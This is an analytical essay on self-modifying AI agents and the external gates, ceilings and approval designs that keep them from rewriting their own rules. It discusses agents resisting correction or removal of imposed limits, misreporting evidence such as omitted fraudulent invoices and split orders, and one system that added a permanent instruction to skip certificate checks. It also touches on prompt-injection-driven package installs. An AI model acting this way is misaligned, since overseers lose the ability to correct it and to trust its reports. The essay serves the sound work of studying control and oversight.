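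A check that closes every gap by forbidding all changes to the kernel blocks improvements as well as sabotage. A check that allows some changes has to tell good kernels from bad ones, which no procedure can do in every case.

An external gate changes the model in one place. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang assume as an axiom that whatever a program outputs runs next. Every proposal takes effect, so the model has no difference between proposing and deciding. Now let a gate G stand between the output and its execution. If program eₙ outputs the successor e′ₙ, then

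eₙ₊₁ = e′ₙ if G accepts e′ₙ, and eₙ₊₁ = eₙ otherwise

If the first program has some property, and G accepts only programs with that property, then every program in the series has it. The program can still draft any text, but G is not part of that text, so no series of steps in the model can rewrite G.

The corollary therefore supports an external gate as much as it supports the worry about self-rewriting systems. It is a reason to keep the $500 limit on a machine the agent cannot write to, rather than only in the agent's own code. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang likewise recommend a human veto over self-modification, regular outside audits, and a gate that is physically and administratively beyond the system's reach.

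They also describe human and institutional oversight as "presently the only" boundary of this kind. That is hard to reconcile with their corollary, which mentions hardware and runtimes, or with existing practice. The *Hyperagents* experiments ran the generated code in containers with a restricted workspace and limits on time and memory, and withheld the final test tasks from the agents.

Their analysis provides an argument against the premise that the improver includes the test. They note that an external reward can replace the internal evaluator without reducing a program's power to rewrite itself, so a program could change every line of its own code while something outside it judged the results. They consider such a program still tethered, and hold that full autonomy requires the criterion to be inside. By that definition, a fully autonomous system does control its own test, but the mathematics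 does not require a system to become fully autonomous.

Designers may still choose to let a system modify the test used to evaluate it. *Hyperagents* kept selection and evaluation fixed partly for safety, but it describes letting agents modify both as a promising direction and reports preliminary results for selection.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang doubt that current language models are programs of the kind their theorem describes. There is no established evidence that deployed models can read and control their own weights, and an agent that rewrites the code around its model leaves the model unchanged. But changing one rule requires far less than complete self-modification, and the purchasing agent doesn't have to understand its weights to edit a settings file.

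The model also gives no grounds for concluding that a particular gate is out of reach, because its programs only write their successors. A real agent also sends messages, runs commands and handles passwords, so it may be able to change far more than its own source code.

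## Whether a system that can change its rules would want to

A purchasing agent that can edit its $500 limit will do so only if something drives it to. Here, an agent "wants" a change if its way of choosing actions favours that change, whether or not it has feelings.

### Why an agent might protect its goals

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their goals from modification. An agent picks the actions it expects to serve its current goal best. Changing that goal is also an action, and it affects everything the agent does afterwards. An agent with a different goal would serve the current one less well, so the agent has a reason not to make the change. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gave the example of an agent that loves books and somehow acquires the goal of burning them, which would make it work against everything it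 had wanted before.

The argument applies only to an agent that pursues a consistent goal and can predict how a change would affect that goal. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to become consistent because inconsistency wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever without ever being better off. A system that examines its own design would look for such weaknesses and remove them. In the limit, it would act as if it were maximising a utility function, which gives every outcome a numerical score. But removing an inconsistency also takes resources, as Omohundro acknowledges, and a purchasing agent has little reason to resolve preference conflicts that never come up in its work.

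Omohundro also admits three exceptions to the tendency of agents to preserve their goals. An agent's utility function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the agent for storing a different one. The function might take up so much memory that it is worth deleting the unused parts. Or an agent might give itself a desire for revenge and let others see it, to deter attackers. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) extends this last case to cooperation, bargaining, promises and resistance to blackmail. In such cases the agent changes its goal because doing so serves its present goal. Some of these exceptions could matter a lot among agents that can inspect each other.

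### Three ways of valuing the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized Omohundro's argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and found that whether it holds depends on how an agent values its future. At each step in their model, the agent chooses an action in the world and also chooses, without restriction, the policy or utility function it will use next. A policy is a rule that picks an action based on everything that has happened so far.

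One example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and earns a reward between 0 and 1 each turn. Because of a bug, it can type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of calculating the value Q of an option:

Hedonistic: Q = E[uₜ₊₁ + γV(π)]

Ignorant: Q = E[uₜ + γV(π)]

Realistic: Q = E[uₜ + γV(πₜ₊₁)]

E is the expected value, and u is the utility function that scores the turn. V is the value of all later turns, calculated the same way, and the policy in brackets is the one the agent assumes will choose its later moves. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward next turn is worth 90% of the same reward now, and a constant reward forever is worth ten times one turn's reward.

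Suppose good play earns 0.6 a turn by the agent's original utility function. After the rewrite, the agent no longer cares about chess, so its play earns only 0.1 a turn by the same function. It makes the same good move this turn whether or not it chooses the rewrite.

| Agent | Value of keeping | Value of rewriting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
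| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keeps |

The hedonistic agent scores each future turn with the utility function it will have by then. After the rewrite, every turn scores 1, for a total of 10. So this agent actively seeks the change, and afterwards it may care only about keeping anyone from reversing it.

The ignorant agent uses its original utility function but overlooks that the rewrite will change how it plays. It expects 0.6 a turn whether or not it rewrites itself, so it might do so by accident. A Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its own computer makes a similar mistake.

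The realistic agent also uses its original utility function, and it correctly predicts that its play will get worse. It expects 0.6 this turn and a discounted total of 0.9 from later turns, or 1.5 in all. It therefore leaves its utility function alone.

Everitt and colleagues prove that this holds in general for realistic agents. If the first policy π₁ is optimal, then at every later step t

Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

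Here h is everything that has happened so far, and Q₁ is the realistic value by the original utility function. The agent's next action is as good by the original utility function as the one its first policy would have chosen, whatever policy it has adopted by then. To see why, consider a next policy that would act badly after some observation. The agent gives every possible observation at least a small probability, so adopting that policy would lower its expected value, and an optimal agent would not do so. The same reasoning applies to each later step. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

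This result supports Omohundro for one kind of agent and contradicts him for the other two. It covers only the utility function, not the information that goes into it. A realistic chess agent might still tamper with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened. Similarly, a purchasing agent could keep its goal of low prices but falsify the invoices it uses to measure them.

### How small errors can grow

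The theorem assumes an agent that always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents that only come close. Their "ε-optimiser" starts with a program whose choices never cost more than ε in expected discounted value, whatever the situation. If it can modify itself, its expected loss at step t can be as high as

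min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

The limit grows exponentially until it reaches the second term, which is the most any agent can earn, so the agent may eventually lose everything. It grows because the agent discounts future rewards. At the first step, a loss of δ at step t counts as a loss of only γᵗ⁻¹δ, and the agent tolerates a discounted loss of up to ε.

With γ = 0.9, an agent can earn a discounted total of at most 10. Let the tolerance ε be 0.1, or 1% of that. The agent might replace itself with a program that works perfectly for 44 steps and then does nothing useful. Discounted from the start, the loss is 10 × 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.097, which is within the tolerance. But from step 45 on, the agent loses everything it could still have earned. The original program would never have made such a large error in any situation, but its replacement isn't bound by the same limit.

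Errors of knowledge don't grow this way. Tětek and colleagues also examined agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs or the wrong discount factor. If the utility function is off by at most 0.01 per step and γ is again 0.9, the agent loses at most 0.2, however long it has been modifying itself. It protects its slightly wrong goal just as a realistic agent protects a correct one, so the goal gets no worse.

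These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues stress that such agents need not do this badly. They also assume that the agent can modify itself without limit and has nobody to correct it. Still, every real agent makes some errors in choosing its actions, so the guarantee from Everitt and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply without some further safeguard.

### Whether anything lasts through deep change

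TsviBT, who writes about AI alignment on internet forums, doubts that most of a capable mind's design would last. On this view, a highly capable mind must have some source of new knowledge, and acquiring that knowledge changes the mind deeply, including the parts that once seemed fundamental. The mind's goals also put pressure on every part of it. A property lasts only if something keeps it in place, so a designer who wants it to last has to know what that something is.

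A goal of Omohundro's kind seems to meet this condition, because the goal itself gives the agent a reason to keep it. But TsviBT's doubts extend to what looks like the core of an agent. For example, a Bayesian reasoner, a program that adjusts the probabilities of its hypotheses as evidence comes in, appears to have a stable core because its rules for updating stay fixed while its hypotheses change. TsviBT argues that the program could rewrite itself until the hypotheses it really uses are no longer the ones stored as "hypotheses".

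A goal's meaning could change when a system's understanding of the world changes. The *Axionic Agency FAQ* gives the example of maximising human welfare, which means different things depending on whether the system understands humans through everyday psychology or molecular biology. Everitt and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a utility function that already gives a definite score to every possible history. A real agent would have to work out how its old goal applies to its new picture of the world, and might change the goal in the process without deciding to.

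The weak point in TsviBT's argument is the premise that new knowledge requires deep change. People have learned a great deal of science with brains that work much as they did before. Others on the forum also doubted that a very capable mind would think it worthwhile to rebuild itself repeatedly. TsviBT offers no experiment or formal model, and concedes that whatever determines a mind's ultimate effects would probably become stable in some sense. The remaining disagreement is about whether designers can tell in advance what that stable part will be. The argument still gives a reason to doubt that a rule will survive merely because it was there at the start.

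### Changes that the evaluator cannot score

In *Reflective Stability and the Sovereign Kernel*, McFadzean (2025) proposes that what must last is a "Sovereign Kernel", which he describes as the minimum structure that an agent needs to evaluate changes to itself. The proposal is part of the Axionic research programme. In the programme's study notes, an agent can use reflection to reject a change but not to decide on one. McFadzean self-published the work in December 2025, without journal review, and lists ChatGPT 5.2, an AI model, as co-author.

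The kernel has three parts. Every irreversible self-change must go through the agent's evaluator, the successor must be a continuation that the agent itself chose, and the standards by which the agent interprets its evaluations must survive. The evaluator E gives a score to a change m made in state s, but only if the change preserves the kernel. The changes that the agent may choose from are then

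Adm(s) = {m : E(s, m) is defined}

The agent picks the change with the highest score. A change that destroys the kernel has no score, so the agent can never choose it. This is McFadzean's Reflective Stability Theorem, and it follows directly from the definitions. He acknowledges that specifying and enforcing the kernel is the hard part.

Leaving a change's score undefined has an advantage over penalising the change. An agent that loses 1,000 points for deleting its evaluator still comes out ahead if it is offered 1,001 points to do so, whereas no offer can outweigh an undefined score.

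An accompanying post, *The Reflective Stability Theorem* (2025), goes further and claims that any agent capable of coherent self-modification must work this way. The post argues that an agent needs the kernel to evaluate any change, so it can't coherently decide to destroy the kernel. But an agent can use an ability now to judge a future in which it no longer has that ability. A patient who agrees to general anaesthesia, for example, chooses to be unable to make decisions for a few hours. An agent that only wants paperclips might calculate that a simple stamping machine would make more of them, and permanently turn itself into one. The realistic value function of Everitt and colleagues gives such a successor an ordinary score, so the score is missing only if a designer chooses to omit it.

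Even then, "undefined for the evaluator" doesn't mean "impossible for the machine". What a machine does with an undefined value depends on its code. Python has a special value, "nan", for results that are not a number. If a programmer gives this value to a prohibited change and then asks for the option with the highest score, the answer depends on the order of the list:

```
max([float("nan"), 5])    # returns nan
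max([5, float("nan")])    # returns 5
```

Every comparison with "nan" is false, so the function keeps whichever option came first, which in the first line is the prohibited change. To prevent this, the programmer has to add code that removes undefined options before the comparison. That code is a gate, and an agent that can write to it may be able to remove it, which is the risk described in Corollary A1.

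McFadzean allows for this by separating the changes an agent can make by deliberate choice from those that are physically possible. Greater capability extends what is physically possible, and he treats protecting the kernel against attack as a matter for security engineering. Another post, *The Sovereign Kernel* (2025), concedes that a system able to rewrite itself can "accidentally or deliberately" destroy these structures. A few paragraphs later it claims that no agent can choose to do so, which is hard to reconcile with "deliberately".

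*Axions as a Type of Agency* (2025) settles the matter by definition. An "Axion" is an agent that can modify itself only in ways that preserve the kernel, so a system that can destroy its kernel by replacing its evaluator is not an Axion. This protects the theorem from counterexamples, but an engineer still has to find out whether a particular machine is an Axion, and no procedure can do so for every possible change. McFadzean therefore proposes a check that is sound but incomplete, and he accepts that it might reject every change and leave the agent unchanged.

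The kernel would also do little to protect most of the rules that people want an AI system to keep, such as a $500 limit. *Boundary Conditions for Self‑Modification* (2025) allows an agent to discard its goals and adopt new values, and treats permanently fixing them as a way of destroying agency.

The posts do try to derive one rule for how to treat others, which is that an agent must not collapse another agent's options. They argue that an agent which sees itself as the author of its future must see similar agents the same way, so it would contradict itself if it valued only its own agency. But an agent can recognise that others make choices without caring about those choices, just as a chess player knows that the opponent has plans and tries to ruin them.

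### Keeping a goal and keeping an imposed rule

An agent that protects its goal won't necessarily protect the rules people have given it. Suppose the purchasing agent's goal is to get supplies cheaply and quickly, and the $500 limit isn't part of that goal. Each request for approval takes a day, so a future without the limit scores higher on that goal. A realistic agent would remove the limit if it could do so without other drawbacks, and its goal would stay the same.

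The conflict is sharper if the rule gives someone else power over the goal. Suppose the company imposes a rule that the manager may rewrite the agent's goal at any time. By Omohundro's argument, the agent has a reason to disable that rule to keep its current goal, because the manager might use it.

Omohundro thought it hopeless to try to keep such systems from improving themselves. If engineers block an agent's access to its own code, he argued, it will treat the block as a problem to solve. If they give it an aversion to changing its code, it might build another agent to do the forbidden work, or add a new layer of software and modify that instead. His conclusion is too strong as a general claim, since an agent may want to get past a barrier but lack the means. But his argument is a good reason for designers not to count on the agent's cooperation.

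The designer could make the rule part of the goal, so that the agent loses utility whenever it spends more than $500 without approval. A realistic agent would then defend the limit, even against the company. If the company later wanted to raise it to $600, the agent would have a reason to prevent the change. Everitt and colleagues list this as a drawback of realistic agents, which resist their designers' attempts to correct a badly specified utility function. If the design relies on the agent's utility function changing as the agent learns what people want, a realistic agent will even want to switch off the learning.

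The goal could instead be to respect whatever limit the company currently sets. The agent would then have no objection to $600. But if it also cares about speed, it has an incentive to influence the company's decision, for instance by leaving the fraudulent invoices out of its report. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) examines this problem in agents that learn new values, where an agent's present values can affect how willing it is to learn new ones and how likely it is to manipulate the learning process. Armstrong argues that the problem is fully solvable for agents that hold a probability distribution over possible utility functions. But he adds that this requirement may be too restrictive, and that nobody yet knew how to build general agents that meet it.

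The Axionic programme also has trouble with imposed changes. According to its FAQ, an agent with an intact kernel can accept modification or shutdown and remains responsive to legitimate authority, but any modification that bypasses the agent's own evaluation is a violation. If the manager edited the settings file without consulting the agent, the agent would have grounds to regard the edit as a takeover, even though the company considered it authorised. An agent that judges which changes to itself are legitimate has much of the authority that the company meant to keep.

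A system can also change its rules without any such conflict of goals, if a rule gets in the way of some of its tasks. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on the *Hyperagents* system. Some of the benchmark tasks used self-signed certificates, which fail the standard check of a website's identity. The part of the system that makes improvements responded by adding a permanent instruction to skip the check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

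## How proposals for self-change pass through the same gate as other actions

In that experiment, the system wrote the instruction into its own code without asking anyone. In a same-gate design, the edit would have needed permission, like any other action.

### From draft to adoption

In many programming languages, a running program can run text as code with a single instruction, often named "eval". The new code has the same powers as the program that ran it, even if nobody has looked at it. McCann (2026) argues in *Governed Metaprogramming for Intelligent Systems* that this step grants authority, so a program should need permission for it. MashinTalk, his company's language for AI workflows, has no such instruction.

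A MashinTalk program can hold a description of any program, including itself, as a "form", a nested data structure that lists that program's steps, their settings and the models they call. A form does nothing by itself, so the program holding it can copy it, edit it or compare it with another form without sending a message or spending money. To run a form, the program sends a request to a governance component, as it does for other actions that affect the outside world, such as calling a model or writing a file.

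McCann's example is a program that classifies texts with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. It changes itself in six steps:

1. The program calls a function named "reflect" and receives its own form.
2. It classifies a text, and the model reports how confident it is.
3. If the confidence is below 0.7, the program makes a copy of its form that names a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6.
4. It submits the copy to the governance component, with the confidence score as evidence.
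5. The governance component inspects the copy.
6. If the copy passes, a ledger records the change and the evidence for it, and the copy becomes the program's new version.

Until the fourth step, the program has only observed itself and drafted a change. McCann proves that no series of operations on forms can produce a running program, because these operations send no requests and running a form requires one. Every request goes through the governance component. The proof depends on the language having no other way to run code. Python has a built-in way to run code without such a request, and McCann leaves open whether the design would work in general-purpose languages.

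The governance component also inspects programs meant to run only once. Otherwise, a program that wasn't allowed to adopt a new version of itself could run the same code as a temporary helper.

### What the inspection can catch

A form f passes the inspection if

capabilities(f) ⊆ allowed capabilities

models(f) ⊆ allowed models

structure(f) satisfies the policies

cost(f) ≤ budget

The new version also can't require any capability that the program proposing it lacks. For example, a purchasing agent with no access to payroll files could not create a successor that reads them. Because a form is finite, each check always ends with an answer. (The working software runs six checks, which include how far to trust the form's source but not its cost.)

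These checks cover how a program is put together, not what it will do. McCann acknowledges that his design guarantees only that every change goes through the gate, not that the gate's policy is good. In his example, the gate would accept Opus if it was on the approved list and within the budget, even if it didn't classify texts better. The only evidence for the change is one model's confidence about one text. Raising the purchasing agent's limit from $500 to $600 would also pass unless someone had written a policy about the limit, because the change needs no new capability.

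McCann tested the software with 51 unit tests, 12 of which cover the inspection. He also checked his proofs with Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. The paper's theorem counts are inconsistent, though. It gives a total of 26, describes six, and then mentions "the remaining 41". The formal rules also have a small gap, because they give no outcome for a draft that passes inspection but needs a capability the proposing program lacks. Such a draft can't run, but the rules don't produce a record of its refusal, even though McCann says that every decision leaves one.

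### Why reflection gets no channel of its own

"Reflection Without Privilege", a paper from the Axionic programme, forbids the part of a system that reviews its work from applying its own corrections, even though that part is supposed to be the careful one. According to the study notes *XI.1*, which summarise the paper, reflection may observe, model and refuse, but may decide only with explicit permission.

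One reason is to prevent "responsibility laundering", a term from the notes. Suppose the purchasing agent's review tool raises the limit by itself and a fraudulent order goes through. The manager can say the tool made the decision, and the tool's developers can say the manager never objected. If the tool can only request a higher limit, someone has to approve the request, and the record shows who did.

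According to the notes, reflection without privilege will probably fail often. Refusals may pile up until nothing gets done, or commitments may keep changing. The programme records both outcomes as findings rather than trying to fix them. That makes sense for research, but a company still needs supplies when its purchasing agent can't get a decision. The work is also at an early stage. Only one of the six design questions in the February 2026 notes is marked as settled, namely whether tools can avoid making decisions that belong to an authority.

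Takahashi (2026), in *Executable Authority Migration to Declared No-Meta Agency*, applies a similar idea to an agent that uses tools. The accompanying software, *no-meta-authority-runtime* (2026), published by Takahashi under the name kadubon, lets an agent propose an action but ignores any argument the agent makes for it. Natural language never authorises a protected action. A small interpreter reads a structured record that permits exactly one next action, checks that action against a list of prohibitions, and writes the result to a ledger that nobody can edit afterwards.

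By default, the software denies network access, password use, package installation and writing to outside systems. The same default applies to updates to the checkers and to the kernel, the core of the software. An agent's request to change the code that checks it is therefore treated like a request to go online. The interpreter or a later gate can still authorise an update.

Takahashi's *No-Meta / Observable-Only Research Series* defines no-meta governance as governance without a privileged controller outside the system. It aims to replace a person's live approval with declared checks that others can rerun, so the gate that refuses an agent's update may eventually have no human in it.

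Both proposals are self-published, Takahashi's on Zenodo, an archive where researchers upload their own work. Takahashi's software includes tests of its own behaviour but no trial with a working agent, and a listing from its first weeks shows that nobody had copied or bookmarked it. Both works are useful as clear statements of the design but not as evidence that it works in practice.

### Tightening and loosening

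*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) reports measurements and gives a rule for which self-changes need a person. Its system, Antahkarana, scores each action for risk and novelty. Based on the score and the type of action, a component called the control ring allows the action, allows it with a notice, or blocks it with varying firmness. Each allowed action receives a single-use token valid only for that action, and the parts of the system that act on the world do nothing without one.

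Antahkarana can propose changes to its own policy, but only in a very small vocabulary. A proposal can move a threshold or block a category of action. The vocabulary has no terms for the tests that proposals must pass, so the system can't express a change to those tests.

A program then sorts each proposal into tightening or loosening and disregards what the proposer claims about it. The idea is easy to make exact. Let v(a) be the old policy's verdict on an action a, and v′(a) the new one's, with stricter verdicts counting as higher. The change is a tightening if

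v′(a) ≥ v(a) for every action a

Since the policy consists of thresholds and blocked categories, the program can reliably tell whether a proposal tightens or loosens it by comparing some numbers and two lists. It could not do so for arbitrary changes to code, because nobody can tell in every case which actions a rewritten program would allow. A proposal that does both, such as one that lowers a threshold but unblocks a category, has to count as loosening. Otherwise, a system could hide a new permission inside a stricter policy.

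A change that tightens a rule can take effect automatically if it passes a series of tests, while one that loosens a rule also needs a person's approval. For example, the purchasing agent could lower its limit to $400 by itself, but it would need the manager's approval to raise it to $600.

One test runs the proposed policy on 500 cases, 432 of which contain an attack that tries to give the system hidden instructions. When Soni ran these attacks against a model with 7 billion parameters, none caused a real action. That is a good result, but even if the attacks were a random sample, a system that fails on average once in 500 attacks would still have about a 42% chance of passing all 432. Real attackers also don't choose their attacks at random. Another test uses recorded cases to compare how many dangers the old and new policies miss and how many false alarms they raise. Each proposal must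 also include a prediction of its effect on recorded cases, and the system closes the proposal if the prediction is wrong.

In Soni's demonstration, the system detected some near misses and proposed lowering the cutoff for notices from 0.80 to 0.59. An action scoring 0.65, which would previously have gone ahead without a notice, would now trigger one. The change passed every test, and the system adopted it without human help. This single example tested only the automatic route. It included no proposal to loosen a rule, so it doesn't show how well people would judge one.

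An unattended system can only become more cautious, which Soni regards as an advantage, but added caution has its own risks. The manager may stop reading notices if there are more of them. Blocking a category of purchases could stop an urgent order for fire extinguishers. Someone who wanted to disrupt the company could stage near misses until the agent blocked half of the company's suppliers, and a person would have to undo each block. Comparing false alarms should catch some of these problems if the recorded cases resemble the new ones.

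### Changes that make the system more capable

Some self-changes are neither tightening nor loosening. If the purchasing agent adopts a better way to compare suppliers, its limit stays at $500. Soni uses a second gate for changes like this, which accepts a proposal only under five conditions:

- The change produces a strict, verified gain and passes an adversarial test. A tie isn't enough.
- The part of the system that makes improvements cannot edit the acceptance criteria.
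- The system can reverse the change in one step.
- The tests are not all old ones that the system may have learned to pass.
- The decision depends on externally verified answers and not on the model's confidence in them.

Soni modelled this gate with 72 possible combinations of inputs and had a program check them all. The five conditions held every time. To test the checker, Soni also gave it five deliberately broken gates, one for each condition, and it caught all five. This is good evidence that the acceptance logic is right in the model, but not that the information reaching the gate is true. If a faulty test showed a gain that never happened, the gate would accept the change and all five conditions would still appear to hold.

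Soni then ran the gate with real models. The gate accepted a small model's proposed strategy for answering questions, and the model's accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20% to 70%. It rejected a second candidate that only made the model more confident and a third that made it less accurate. The gate accepted no changes on tasks that a capable model could already do.

The increase is large, but Soni doesn't report how many questions the test contained. With ten questions it would mean going from two correct answers to seven, and luck could account for some of that. The gain also came from a single run and one accepted strategy, so it hardly supports the paper's claim that improvement "compounds". There was no version with a looser gate for comparison, so we can't tell how many useful changes this one would reject.

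According to Soni, the governed path adds 0.021 milliseconds to a request that takes about 270 milliseconds. That figure covers only the checks on ordinary requests. Testing a self-change takes far longer because it means running a model on a whole set of questions.

Soni acknowledges that the formal models are small and leave out the learned part that scores risk, and that all the results come from the project's own tests. An outside challenge was planned but not finished. The rules for ordinary actions survived six further releases of the software, but these were new versions of the runtime, not changes the system made to itself.

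Antahkarana has a looser same-gate design than McCann's MashinTalk, where a self-change is the same kind of request as a call to a model. Antahkarana's control ring checks ordinary actions, while self-changes go through a separate set of tests that reuses some of the earlier ones. Both paths share the audit record and the rule that nothing takes effect without a verdict.

### What a single gate gains

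The main benefit of a single gate is that a system can't get an action through by calling it something else. If the company had a separate maintenance channel with lighter checks, an agent that wanted to place a $5,000 order could file a "settings update" to raise its limit, then place the order. With a single gate, the manager who would have refused the order also reviews the update.

A single record also makes it easier to find out why something happened. If an auditor asks why nobody reviewed a $580 order in July, the record can show that the limit had been $600 since May, who approved the increase, and what evidence the agent gave for it. The auditor could then discover that the agent had left out two fraudulent invoices. Soni's and McCann's systems both store the evidence for an adopted change with the change. If orders and settings were in separate logs, someone would have to match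 them up, and one of the logs might be missing.

If the manager suspects that something is wrong with the agent, a single gate also lets them stop its orders and its self-changes together by refusing everything. If self-changes went through a separate channel, an agent that could no longer place orders might still be editing its own settings.

The drawback of a single gate is that one fault in it exposes everything behind it, whereas separate gates would each have to fail. A single gate also puts important requests in the same queue as trivial ones, so a manager who has just approved fifty orders for toner may approve a change to the limit just as routinely.

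### When one change affects every later action

The main objection to a same-gate design is that a self-change affects later actions too. A bad $700 order costs the company at most $700. If the agent's limit rises to $5,000 and it places 20 orders that month, it can spend up to $100,000 without review. A gate that treats both requests alike seems badly suited to the request for a higher limit.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) makes this objection about software packages. When a coding agent installs a package, it can then do anything the package can do, so the permissions someone approved no longer describe the running agent. This is especially dangerous if an attacker prompted the installation by hiding instructions in something the agent read. The attacker then gets more than one unauthorised action, because the agent keeps its wider powers for the rest of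 the session.

A self-change can also undermine the reasons for trusting the agent. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a coding agent that a user has authorised to find out why a test fails. Later the agent saves some untrusted output as a rule for itself, or replaces a local test with one that uses the network. It still has its original permissions, but the user evaluated only the earlier version. Similarly, a manager might trust the purchasing agent because its last hundred requests were honest. If the agent then switches to a different underlying model, those requests are evidence only about the previous agent.

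This is a good objection to applying the same test to every action, but a weaker one to using the same gate, because one gate can apply stricter tests when more is at stake.

A special gate for self-changes would also miss cases where permissions go out of date even though the agent hasn't changed. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the examples of a security control that fails and an environment that moves outside the conditions in which the agent was tested. Zhang and Zhang add the case of an agent that finishes testing some code and starts releasing it to users. The agent is the same, but its next action has much larger consequences. A gate that checks every action could catch all of these changes.

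### Stricter tests at the same gate

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working system of this kind, in which coding agents help scientists run computations. An agent can edit files in the user's project folders without asking. It needs confirmation to write anywhere else in the user's home directory, because the file might be part of its own configuration and the edit could change what it is allowed to do. Submitting a computing job also requires confirmation. The developers added the distinction between folders after trying out the system, and they have not yet exempted any whole type of action from confirmation.

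Sorting by folder is simple, and the user can tell that a proposed change needs attention without understanding it. But this method works only if nothing in the project folders can alter the agent's permissions or instructions.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests computing a digital fingerprint of an agent's instructions, model, tools and memory, and tying the agent's passwords to it. If any of these changes, the passwords stop working until someone authorises the agent again. But an ordinary fingerprint changes completely if a single comma does, so an agent that took notes would lock itself out after every note. The fingerprint would somehow have to reflect what the text means.

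Zhang and Zhang have the user set two boundaries in advance so that the agent doesn't need approval after every change. One is a ceiling B, the set of everything the agent could ever be allowed to do under this grant of authority. The other is a list of the kinds of change that leave the grant in force. If the agent changes in a way that isn't on the list, a monitor outside its control suspends the grant, even if the agent's next action is harmless.

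Below the ceiling, the agent's active authority can move. If the system proposes some new authority at time t, the agent receives at most

Pₜ = Pₜ(proposed) ∩ B

that is, the part of the proposal that lies under the ceiling. A reduction can take effect at once, while an expansion needs evidence of a kind that the user specified beforehand.

Suppose the manager gives the purchasing agent a starting spending limit of $500, which can later be raised to at most $800. The permission still holds if the agent adopts new ways of comparing suppliers, but it ends if the agent's model is changed.

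| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent proposes a limit of $300 | It takes effect at once |
| It proposes $600, with the required evidence | The limit becomes $600 |
| It proposes $5,000, with the required evidence | The limit becomes $800 |
| It proposes $600 without the evidence | The limit stays where it is |
| It switches to another model and orders $20 of paper | The grant is suspended and the order waits |

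Here a person sets a ceiling on loosening once, and any loosening within it depends on the evidence, whereas Soni's rule requires a person to approve every loosening. The manager is interrupted much less often, but any mistake in the ceiling applies until someone notices it.

Zhang and Zhang prove that no self-change can take the agent's effects beyond the ceiling. For an action a in state S, the argument is a chain:

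effects(S, a) ⊆ request(a) ⊆ Pₜ ⊆ B

The proof requires three conditions: the action's real effects lie within the request as the monitor interprets it, the request lies within the active authority, and the active authority lies within the ceiling. A program can easily enforce the last two. The first is an assumption, which fails if the payment software ignores tax and shipping, because an $800 request may then cost the company $864. The proof also requires that every relevant action go through the monitor. It shows that the damage an agent can do is limited, but not that the agent's actions under the ceiling are what the user wanted.

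Evidence for an expansion needs the same caution. An agent that has completed a hundred orders without a complaint may deserve a higher limit, but it may also have split large orders into small ones to build up that record. Zhang and Zhang point out that if the agent can produce the evidence itself, the only firm guarantee is the ceiling. A tighter guarantee requires something the agent can't produce with its existing authority, such as a test run by someone else or a new signature from the user. The ceiling stays fixed until the user replaces it with a new grant, whatever evidence the agent's own work provides.

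## Who may change the gate

The purchasing agent could also propose a change to the approval process, such as letting an order go ahead automatically if the manager hasn't answered within three days. If every proposal has to pass the gate, this one does too, even though it would change the gate. The proposal could go through a second gate instead, but then the agent might propose a change to the second gate, and that proposal would need a third.

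The company has four options. It could forbid any change to the approval process. It could set up a stricter procedure for such changes, though it would then have to say who may change that procedure. It could let the process judge its own replacement, so that the manager would review a change to the three-day rule the same way as an order for toner. Or it could let people outside the process decide, such as the company's directors.

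### A gate that nobody may change

Soni's release gate partly works this way. The part of the system that makes improvements can't edit the acceptance criteria, but Soni can. To prevent anyone from changing them, a designer would need something like a chip that can't be reprogrammed.

A permanent gate ends the regress, and an auditor has to examine it only once. But any mistake in it, such as a price check that ignores tax and shipping, is also permanent. The company would eventually replace the chip, so in practice whoever can replace it decides what the gate checks.

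### A higher gate for every gate

An interpreter is a program that runs other programs by applying rules for what each expression means. In a reflective tower, a second interpreter runs the first, a third runs the second, and so on. A program in the tower can change the rules of the interpreter that runs it. Researchers built such towers starting in the 1980s but found them very hard to reason about, because a program could change what its own expressions meant while it was running.

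In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) puts a gate between each level and the next. A program may propose a change to the level above it, but must attach a proof that the change satisfies the gate's policy. A person, a language model or a search program can write the proposal and the proof, and nobody has to trust them, because a small program checks the proof.

The example uses a language that writes the function before its inputs, so (+ 1 2) means 1 + 2 and gives 3. The expression (2 3 4) would normally be an error, because 2 isn't a function. The proposed new rule says that a number in first position multiplies whatever follows it, so that (2 3 4) gives 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. The gate's policy admits only conservative extensions, which leave every existing result as it was:

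if old(p) = v, then new(p) = v, for every program p

The new rule satisfies this. Some programs that used to fail now produce a number, but (+ 1 2) is still 3. The proposal comes with a proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. The proof passes, and the rule takes effect.

A second proposal wraps the interpreter in a step that doubles every numerical result, so (+ 1 2) would give 6. No proof exists that this change is a conservative extension, so the gate rejects it before it reaches the running system.

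A program can also change a gate's policy, but only if the gate one level up accepts the change. For the lowest gate to accept the doubling step, the gate above it would first have to accept a weaker policy for the lowest gate.

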